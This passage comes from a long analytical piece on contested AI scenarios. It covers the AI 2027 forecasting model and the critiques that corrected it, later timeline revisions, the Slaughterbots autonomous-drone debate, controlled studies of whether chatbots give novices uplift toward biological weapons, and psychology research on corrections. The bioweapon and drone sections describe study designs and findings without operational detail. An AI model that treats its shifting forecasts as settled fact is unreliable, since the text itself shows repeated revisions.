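titotal, the physicist who had criticised Yudkowsky's molecular machines, was at first content to wait for the scenario's predictions to fail. The story kept spreading, so titotal read the model's code instead and published a very long critique in June 2025. Lifland had looked over a draft for factual errors.

The main target was the superexponential curve. The team had described it in words without giving an equation, so titotal worked one out. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after time *t* is

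*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − (1 − *r*)*t*/*T*)^(ln 2 / ln *r*).

When *t* reaches *T*/(1 − *r*), the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that, the equation produces nonsense. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number.

As titotal acknowledged, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation before then. The model also stopped using this formula once the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. A more serious problem is that the breaking point depends only on *T* and *r*, so it comes at the same time however little today's AIs can do. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035.

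Because so much depended on *r*, titotal thought it "crazy" that the forecasters had set it at 0.9 in every run. They had also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's own graph had error bars.

titotal found the reasons for choosing this curve weak. One was that companies had started to release models sooner after training them. This makes progress look faster than it really is, so it counts against a speed-up, if it counts at all. Another was that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. But that was based on few data points, and METR had warned that it might be a one-time gain from a new kind of training. titotal drew several other curves that fitted the same data and led to very different futures. Run on past dates, the model also failed to reproduce what had already happened. And a graph that the team had shared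 showed a curve that the model had not produced.

### What the authors conceded

The team had offered a bounty for criticism of the model and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The team replied briefly at first and in detail some months later.

| Criticism | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code miscalculated how much AI was speeding up research | Conceded | The fix moved the median for a superhuman coder about nine months later |
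| The model did not reproduce the past | Conceded, and blamed largely on a bug | The match improved for the superexponential curve and got worse for the exponential one |
| The argument from faster releases was mistaken | Conceded | Lifland agreed to delete it |
| The 10% rule had no uncertainty attached | Fixed | Lifland varied it in an updated version |
| Many curves fit the data | Agreed | None, though the authors said the point would have suited their own blog |
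| Superexponential growth had too much weight | Rejected | The authors decided that the original 45% had been too low |
| People should not base life decisions on such a model | Rejected | None |

The authors didn't take credit for the better match with the past. They wrote that they had not tested for it before publishing and "got lucky".

Together, the corrections, most of them prompted by the two critics, had a much larger effect than the nine-month shift from that one bug. In the time horizon version with Lifland's inputs, they moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors called such errors normal in a young field, citing an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which correcting some key inputs would move the median from about 2040 to about 2030.

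The model was meant to show that 2027 was plausible, and a 30% probability is enough for that. But it had also made the scenario look carefully researched, and readers who had taken August 2027 as a finding now had to add more than two years to that date.

The authors admitted that their original thinking about superexponential growth was "underdeveloped" and offered better arguments. They argued that an AI far more capable than people would beat them at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. They also argued that long tasks have a lot in common. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new knowledge, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly requires more of the same skill at planning and catching mistakes. These arguments support some kind of acceleration, but not the 10% rule in particular.

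They defended using the model for decisions by arguing that nobody can avoid having a forecast. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI will not make the degree worthless before it pays off, even if they never put a number on it. The modelers would rather have intuition and a flawed model than intuition alone. That is a good argument for building models, but readers who see a precise date may not discount it as heavily as the modelers do.

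In April 2025, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, because he suspected the model had mistakes that he had not found. In August 2026, he wrote in AI Futures Project's update that he was glad he had discounted the model's forecast. The same update lists "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, including how much the answer depends on whether growth is superexponential. By then the authors were giving most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers, for which the shape of the curve matters less.

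### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project has published a record of when both men expected AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives their medians from 2025 and one later update.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland, in December: early results from the model and high scores on RE-Bench |
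| February 2025 | 2028 | Unchanged | Kokotajlo: Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between tests and real work, and slower gains from pretraining |
| April 2025 | Unchanged | 2031 | Lifland: the finished model's dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | Unchanged | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Unchanged | Kokotajlo: mentioned a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
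| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in the scenario. Lifland: first results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: the new model, adjusted because he thought progress after full coding automation would be faster |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in AI coding |

The best evidence that criticism changed a forecast is from July 2025, when Lifland moved his by two years and named the corrections as a cause. But he also named downlift, the finding that AI tools can slow programmers down, and did not say how much each contributed.

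Criticism had a less direct effect on the next change. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on December 31, replaced the original model and put full coding automation three to five years later than the original had, mainly because the project now expected less help from AI in the years before that point. The project credited titotal with some useful considerations, but it had rebuilt the whole model, so nobody can say how many of those years were due to the critique.

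In 2026 the group mostly forecast two nearer milestones. An *Automated Coder* exists when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. The group's median forecasts for both milestones follow.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated cause of the change |
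|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more forecasting methods and updated inputs |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's | First of these dates for this milestone |
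| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

New developments in AI drove the move back to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited new test results for three models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, meanwhile, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

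The August update changed the definition of the forecast as well as the dates. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then the group had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing development, and its members had not all assumed the same thing. The new definition could therefore account for part of the difference between April and August, although the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter.

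None of this vindicates the April 2025 model, and neither would the arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027. The model's bugs made its dates too early, and fixing them was right given the evidence at the time.

### The most likely year and the middle year

In a note added to the foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues distinguish their most likely year from their medians, and the two can differ considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over the following decades. The most likely year, or *mode*, is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster also thinks there is a 72% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

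The group's website added a third kind of date, calculated by setting every input to its median and running the model once. This date can differ from the median of all the runs because a few unlucky inputs can delay a milestone by decades, while lucky ones can bring it forward by only a few years.

In January 2026 the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with this third kind of date, which made the change look larger than it was. They also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the site was showing the result for Lifland's inputs, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 at publication to December 2030.

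AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong but "tricky", and accepted some of the blame because it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence. It published the record of past forecasts and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

Voss (2026) repeated the error in October, after it had been corrected. The article, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the website Auton AI News, reported that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median from 2027 to 2034. Neither year matches the published record for those dates. By October, AI Futures Project had published its April and August updates, both of which moved his forecast earlier.

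The group fixed its forecasting model but didn't change the scenario, apart from adding a note to the foreword, so superintelligence still arrives in 2027. Before publication, the team had kept that year partly for convenience. After publication, there was a better reason to keep it, because nobody can judge whether a scenario was right if the team revises it whenever its views change.

The group published its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a proposal for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look*, 2026), not a corrected edition of *AI 2027*, which was explicitly "not a recommendation".

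### Marking the story against reality

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the story with what had happened. They calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The overall pace in February was about 0.65. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

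In August the group put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. The story starts at about 2025.25 on the calendar and has full coding automation at 2027.0, so at three quarters of the speed the date becomes

2025.25 + (2027.0 − 2025.25)/0.75 ≈ 2027.6,

or the middle of 2027. At 60% of the speed it would be early 2028.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged them. In February they first averaged the predictions within each category, which gave 58–66%. Averaging all the predictions without grouping them gave 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average, but they considered this a worse guide. In August they dropped some old predictions and split one measure in two, so the rise from 65% to 70–90% partly reflects a change in what they measured.

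AI Futures Project reported several misses. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges its AI projects, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, is secure enough by then to keep out criminal hacking groups. The group thought Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of this because neither was secure against current AI agents. The scenario was more accurate about how far China was behind (about six months, against an estimated seven in reality) and about early 2026, which it had labelled "Coding Automation".

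AI 2027's biggest numerical error was its prediction for a survey of how much people care about AI, which showed no progress. The team wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year before. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, which makes their impression less reliable than the survey. A team member agreed that, with nothing else to go on, readers should trust the survey more, but added that public concern doesn't make AI improve faster or slower, so perhaps the measure should never have counted towards the pace. Leaving it out would have produced an earlier date. That may well be the right decision, but such decisions are easier to trust when forecasters make them before they see the results.

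### November 2026

On 5 November METR published a report on AI progress inside Anthropic, after eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined score from many tests since October 2025, up from about 15. The new rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

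METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself, and stressed how uncertain this was. It had ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the explanation, but the public version of the report omits the evidence.

Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the speed-up of AI research had been one of the measures on which reality lagged furthest behind the scenario. The August forecast from the group's model gave a speed-up this large by November a chance of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the fastest of the three authors'.

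They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AIs' *research taste*, their judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending what Anthropic's staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also filtered their existing model's simulated futures, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Half of these had a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. That figure should be treated as weak evidence, since it comes from the small share of simulated futures that happened to match one surprising estimate. They discussed why the model had gone wrong without reaching a firm conclusion, and said they had published quickly because of the urgency.

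All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), Kokotajlo wrote on X that the forecast made him feel fear, sadness and anger.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the forecasters had moved too far. He agreed with the direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. The question also applies to the forecasters, who had noted in April that some company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than they themselves did, but gave this little weight. An outside investigation persuaded them when the companies' statements had not, which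 is reasonable because the companies benefit from being believed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but then became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. METR had measured how much AI was speeding up AI research. It had not studied the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at research to one that beats experts at nearly everything. Sceptics doubt this step will be quick because it needs data from the world outside AI research. Tadepalli suggested that more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, was another likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

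The two nearer milestones are easier to check than a superintelligence's use of chemistry, but they may not settle whether the forecasts were right. Since August, the forecasts have applied only if nobody slows AI down, and the November update called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown. If either happens, a missed date will no longer show that the forecasts were wrong.

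## Weapons scenarios: killer drones and AI-assisted pathogens

Specialists have disputed in detail the premises of two scenarios about weapons. In one, cheap drones hunt people down by the thousand. In the other, a chatbot helps someone with no training start a pandemic. Anyone who doubts the dates in *AI 2027* can wait and see, but waiting is a poor way to check a scenario about a weapon. People have argued about the drones since 2017, mostly in articles and interviews, while the argument about chatbots led to controlled experiments within a year.

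### The film

In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, released an eight-minute film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge. He tells the audience that a $25 million order would buy enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and student activists. At the end Russell appears as himself and says that the film "shows the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have".

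Before the film, Russell tried making the argument in Geneva in 2015, speaking to diplomats from the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty (Russell, 2022). Campaigners had mostly warned that autonomous weapons would hit civilians by mistake, which he came to think was the wrong emphasis. He argued that if a weapon needs no human supervisor, one person can launch any number of them, so even a small, cheap one becomes a weapon of mass destruction. He recalls that the American and British delegations were not pleased.

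Russell also wanted to replace the image of the Terminator, which made the public think that autonomous weapons were science fiction. In an interview about the production (Crowder, 2017), he said that little of his one-page outline survived and that the production company came up with the scene with the chief executive. Many of his colleagues in AI thought the presentation was real. At the CCW meeting where the film premiered, the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

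### What Paul Scharre disputed

A month later, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) responded to the film in *IEEE Spectrum*. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction".

He objected to four of the film's assumptions, not to the idea that someone could build the drone. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece critical of the film, quotes them: governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The US government was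 already working on ways to jam, shoot down and ensnare small drones, and he wrote that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would help, because it would not prevent a terrorist from adapting a hobby drone and might not cover the film's drones, which kill selectively.

Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and thought the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's pessimism about a ban. In a second article, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technologically feasible, and that their disagreements had "as much to do with sociology, politics, and how human institutions react" as with engineering.

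In a passage reproduced by DSIAC, a US defence information centre, he noted that 13 homemade drones had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but thought it unlikely that non-state groups could reach the scale of mass destruction.

In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre, citing the film, ran a laboratory test of one premise by setting off a small charge against a model of a head. It concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. Scharre had never disputed this, so the result did not resolve his disagreement with Russell.

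### The sequel

FLI released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before another CCW conference. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, acknowledged on FLI's behalf that some people had criticised the first film as unrealistic and technically unfeasible, but answered that since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". FLI gave the same answer in its press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021).

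FLI therefore defended the scenario without changing any of its premises. The sequel adds new attacks on civilians and presents a treaty as the solution, along the lines the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends. The newsletter and press release don't discuss nets, jammers or any other defences, which were central to Scharre's argument.

The evidence of battlefield use was also weaker than FLI suggested. Russell cites the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone the size of a dinner plate. Quoting a 2021 UN report, he writes that Kargus in Libya in 2020 autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, but he added the word "autonomously". The UN investigators did not establish that a Kargu had chosen its own targets or killed anyone. FLI could call the Kargu a slaughterbot because it used the word for any weapon that finds, selects and kills people without human intervention.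 Even on Russell's reading, the case supports the one premise that Scharre had already granted.

Russell was more willing to compromise on the remedy than to change the story. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed banning only small ones, almost exactly the kind shown in the film. The ban would set a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. The major powers could then keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell considered this better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

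### What later warfare has shown

The war in Ukraine has supported the premise that drones can be mass-produced, though these drones are larger than the film's and both sides use them mostly against each other's forces. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Scharre told 80,000 Hours that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines. He said that people controlled most of them remotely and that the drones weren't "really working cooperatively in any way". Drones that coordinate with one another, as the film's do, would be a much bigger change, which he expected over several decades.

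Autonomy has advanced since then, but people still pick most of the targets. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, wrote in July that small attack drones mostly have human pilots, with software taking over for the last stretch of the flight. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, says more than 200 companies in the country develop or make drones with AI. The defence ministry wants AI and machine vision on every drone at the front. A month later another Ukrainian report, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), noted that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. Still, the Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 to 30 years now looks much too long. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully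 autonomous drones is plausible within a few years.

Both sides of the 2017 argument were partly wrong about defences. The film's chief executive calls his drones unstoppable, yet according to Choussat three quarters of some types never reach their targets. Ukrainians have hung miles of netting over their roads, a defence similar to Scharre's chicken wire. But Choussat also reports that drones cause 80% of the casualties in the war. If a defender stops three out of four drones, the attacker needs four for every hit, which is affordable when each costs a few hundred dollars. Radio jamming has been the most important defence so far, but it works by cutting the link between drone and pilot, which autonomous drones don't need.

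The premises about governments and terrorists have gained less support. Choussat believes that drones for mass killing are coming, but concedes that most countries have no motive to build them. He expects rogue states to want them more than great powers do. He also revises the scenario to fix a technical weakness. The film's drones recognise particular people, but he worries mainly about drones that attack anyone they find, because machines are still bad at telling people apart. Russell, who did not make this revision, had thought the ability to select victims was one of the things that made these weapons worse than nuclear ones.

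Governments have not adopted the film's remedy either. The CCW's conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, but the CCW works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. Delegates gave an expert group two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal status open. Tegmark called this an "empty agreement" (quoted in Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Russia had changed its argument since the film's premiere. Its ambassador had dismissed the weapons as decades away, but its delegation now argued that existing law already governs them.

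### A classroom exercise with no comparison group

The pathogen scenario first became public through a class exercise, which Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in June 2023 in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* They had asked students without a scientific background to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and offered advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that such systems would put pandemic agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training.

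A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that current systems could supply only some of the missing steps, but that there was a substantial risk that AI systems would supply all of them within two to three years.

The students had not tried the same task with an ordinary search engine. Biology textbooks and papers are online, so a chatbot may have told them only what they would have found anyway. A forum writer called 1a3orn pressed this objection against research of this kind in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made it general in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), where they argued that researchers should measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what existing technology already allows. For a novice attempting some task, that is

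uplift = P(success with chatbot and internet) − P(success with internet alone).

The class had looked only at the first term, and had counted plausible answers on a screen as success.

### The controlled studies

In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, the first large comparison of attack planning with and without a chatbot. Their teams played the attackers and wrote the plans. OpenAI followed within days with *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Anthropic reported a smaller trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

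Two studies from February 2026 tested novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research group Active Site had them attempt tasks in a physical laboratory that stood in for producing a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Scale AI and SecureBio had them only answer questions on a computer. In all five studies, the comparison group could use the internet but not a chatbot.

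| Study | Participants | Outcome measure | Result with a chatbot, against internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Experts' scores for how viable a written plan was | No statistically significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
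| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of about ten or fewer | Score for a written plan | 63% against 25%, each give or take 13 points |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices, randomly assigned | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, not statistically significant |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices | Accuracy on eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

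The two null results of 2024 were weak evidence of safety. RAND had only four teams without a chatbot, so it could detect only a large effect. OpenAI corrected its statistics for making many comparisons, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this hid a real improvement among the biologists.

By 2026, novices with chatbots had answered written test questions far better than novices without them. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But in laboratory tests, novices with chatbots were no more likely to finish their tasks than those without. Someone who can get a correct answer from a chatbot may still be unable to carry it out in the laboratory.

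Active Site's result is compatible with a wide range of effects, however. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with a chatbot to 6 points better. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more than half the time. The chatbot group also tended to get further through the individual tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled these tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

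Amodei's range of two to three years ended in July 2026. The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, at the early end of that range, and found that the models came nowhere near supplying a beginner with every missing step. But it tested the models of mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those of December 2026.

### How the public claims moved

The scenarios about AI-assisted pathogens became milder at first. In a preliminary report in October 2023, RAND warned that chatbots could give guidance useful for planning a biological attack. Its finished study found that chatbots gave no measurable advantage over the internet, but left open what later models might do. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

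In 2025 the claims became more alarming again. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, saying it had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. At RAND itself, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that earlier assessments had been too reassuring, partly because those assessments assumed that practical skill cannot be put into words.

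The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also warned that AI could create new ways to make harmful pathogens. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that novices with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for one difficult laboratory procedure. This was again a written test. Active Site's laboratory result came out two months later.

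In the original scenario, a chatbot lets anyone start a pandemic. By 2025 the companies were claiming only that they could not rule out serious help to a novice. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but a null result can hardly refute it unless the trial is very large.

### Why one dispute produced experiments

Critics of the MIT exercise pointed out that nobody had measured how much a chatbot helps compared with a search engine, and the next study was designed to make that comparison. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to one or the other and scoring what they produce. The dispute over drones can't be tested this way, because nobody can randomly assign governments to worlds with and without cheap drones and count how many build weapons of mass destruction. Scharre recognized this in 2018, when he said the disagreement was about politics and institutions.

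A laboratory trial with 153 people is also expensive, so someone has to want the result enough to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to strengthen their safeguards if a model reached a stated level of danger, so a measurement could affect how they released a product. Anthropic's 2025 decision shows how such a rule can work even when the evidence is unclear, because the company had to act once it could not rule out the danger. No government had made its position on a drone treaty depend on whether nets stop drones.

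Part of the drone dispute could still be tested. An army can measure what share of a swarm gets past a given set of nets, jammers and guns. Some armies have probably done so, but they have good reason to keep the results secret.

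## Experiments on corrections and on the pull of stories

Colonel Hamilton corrected his story about the rogue drone after about ten days, and Drexler called grey goo obsolete in 2004, but both stories kept circulating. This may be partly because of how people remember stories. For decades psychologists have given people a story, told them that part of it was false, and then asked questions to test whether they still relied on the false part. People often do, even when they remember the correction, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*.

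### The warehouse fire

The best-known demonstration is by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan. Psychologists usually cite their 1994 article, but *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) had already described two of the experiments.

Students read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In an early message, a fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. A police investigator then reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, the investigator reports that the closet had been empty all along.

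The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task, and then answered a questionnaire. Some questions tested recall of facts from the messages. Ten others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers that relied on the paint, the gas or someone's carelessness in storing them.

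In the first experiment, with 61 students, those who read the correction gave 3.40 such answers on average and those who never read it gave 3.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet 80% of the students who read the correction could recall it. A third group read that the closet was empty from the start and that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered what the shop sold, but they gave only 1.13 such answers on average. Students therefore used the paint and gas in their answers only when those items could explain the fire, even if they remembered them.

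The second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether a *causal alternative*, a replacement explanation, would help. Some students read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which pointed to arson.

| What the students read | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 |
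| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty", then the rags | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| An empty closet from the start, then the rags | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone made almost no difference. Adding the rags to the correction closed about three quarters of the gap between the students who read no correction and those who never read about the paint. Better memory of the correction can't explain this, because 75% of the students who read about the rags recalled the correction, compared with 95% of those who read the correction alone. The students who read about the rags still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the other groups that had read about those materials, so the rags did not make them forget.

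These were small groups reading a single text, though psychologists have since found the effect with many other texts. The students' inferences may also have been reasonable. The correction did not retract the oily smoke and the explosions, which a warehouse full of paper and pencils does not explain, so a student who still suspected the paint might have thought the police were wrong about the closet. But when Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the students in the first experiment blamed the paint and gas, so most of those who had used the false clue in their inferences did not endorse it when asked.

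### Why the false part survives

*The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reviews two explanations of the effect, which could both be true. In one, readers build a mental model of the event, a picture of what happened and why, and then fail to update it fully. Without the paint, they have no cause for the fire, so they continue to use the paint to explain it. In the other, memory stores both the false claim and the correction. A question about explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, while remembering that there was no paint takes effort. The effect is stronger when people have encountered the false claim repeatedly, are older, or are tested after a longer delay, which supports this second explanation.

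Both explanations account for why the arson evidence worked. The rags fill the gap in people's mental model of the fire, and they also give people something true to recall. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a study of debunking methods, repeats the recommendation that a replacement explanation should be about as relevant and complex as the one it replaces.

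Until recently nobody had looked at the mental models themselves. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. Either a journalist or a blogger blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and either a journalist or a blogger later retracted the accusation. Half the participants learned the type of source just before each statement, and half only afterwards. After the accusation and again after the retraction, the researchers asked participants what they thought was going on.

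A source's credibility mattered only to readers who knew about it while reading. They relied more on a journalist's accusation than on a blogger's, and less on an accusation that a journalist had retracted. This counts against a pure retrieval explanation, which predicts that credibility should matter as long as readers know about it by the time they answer. The mental models accounted for the whole effect of the accuser's credibility but only about a quarter of the effect of the retractor's, so something else must also have contributed. The questions may also have encouraged people to build a more detailed model than they would have on their own.

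The effect is less reliable when the false claim does not explain an event. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on impressions of people. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, including, in one version, that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. After retracting that claim, the researchers found only mixed evidence that it still affected what participants thought of him. If this pattern holds more widely, a false premise should be hardest to dislodge when it explains why the scenario's catastrophe happens.

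### How much do corrections help?

Researchers usually express the size of such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Some report a correlation *r* instead, which converts as

*d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²).

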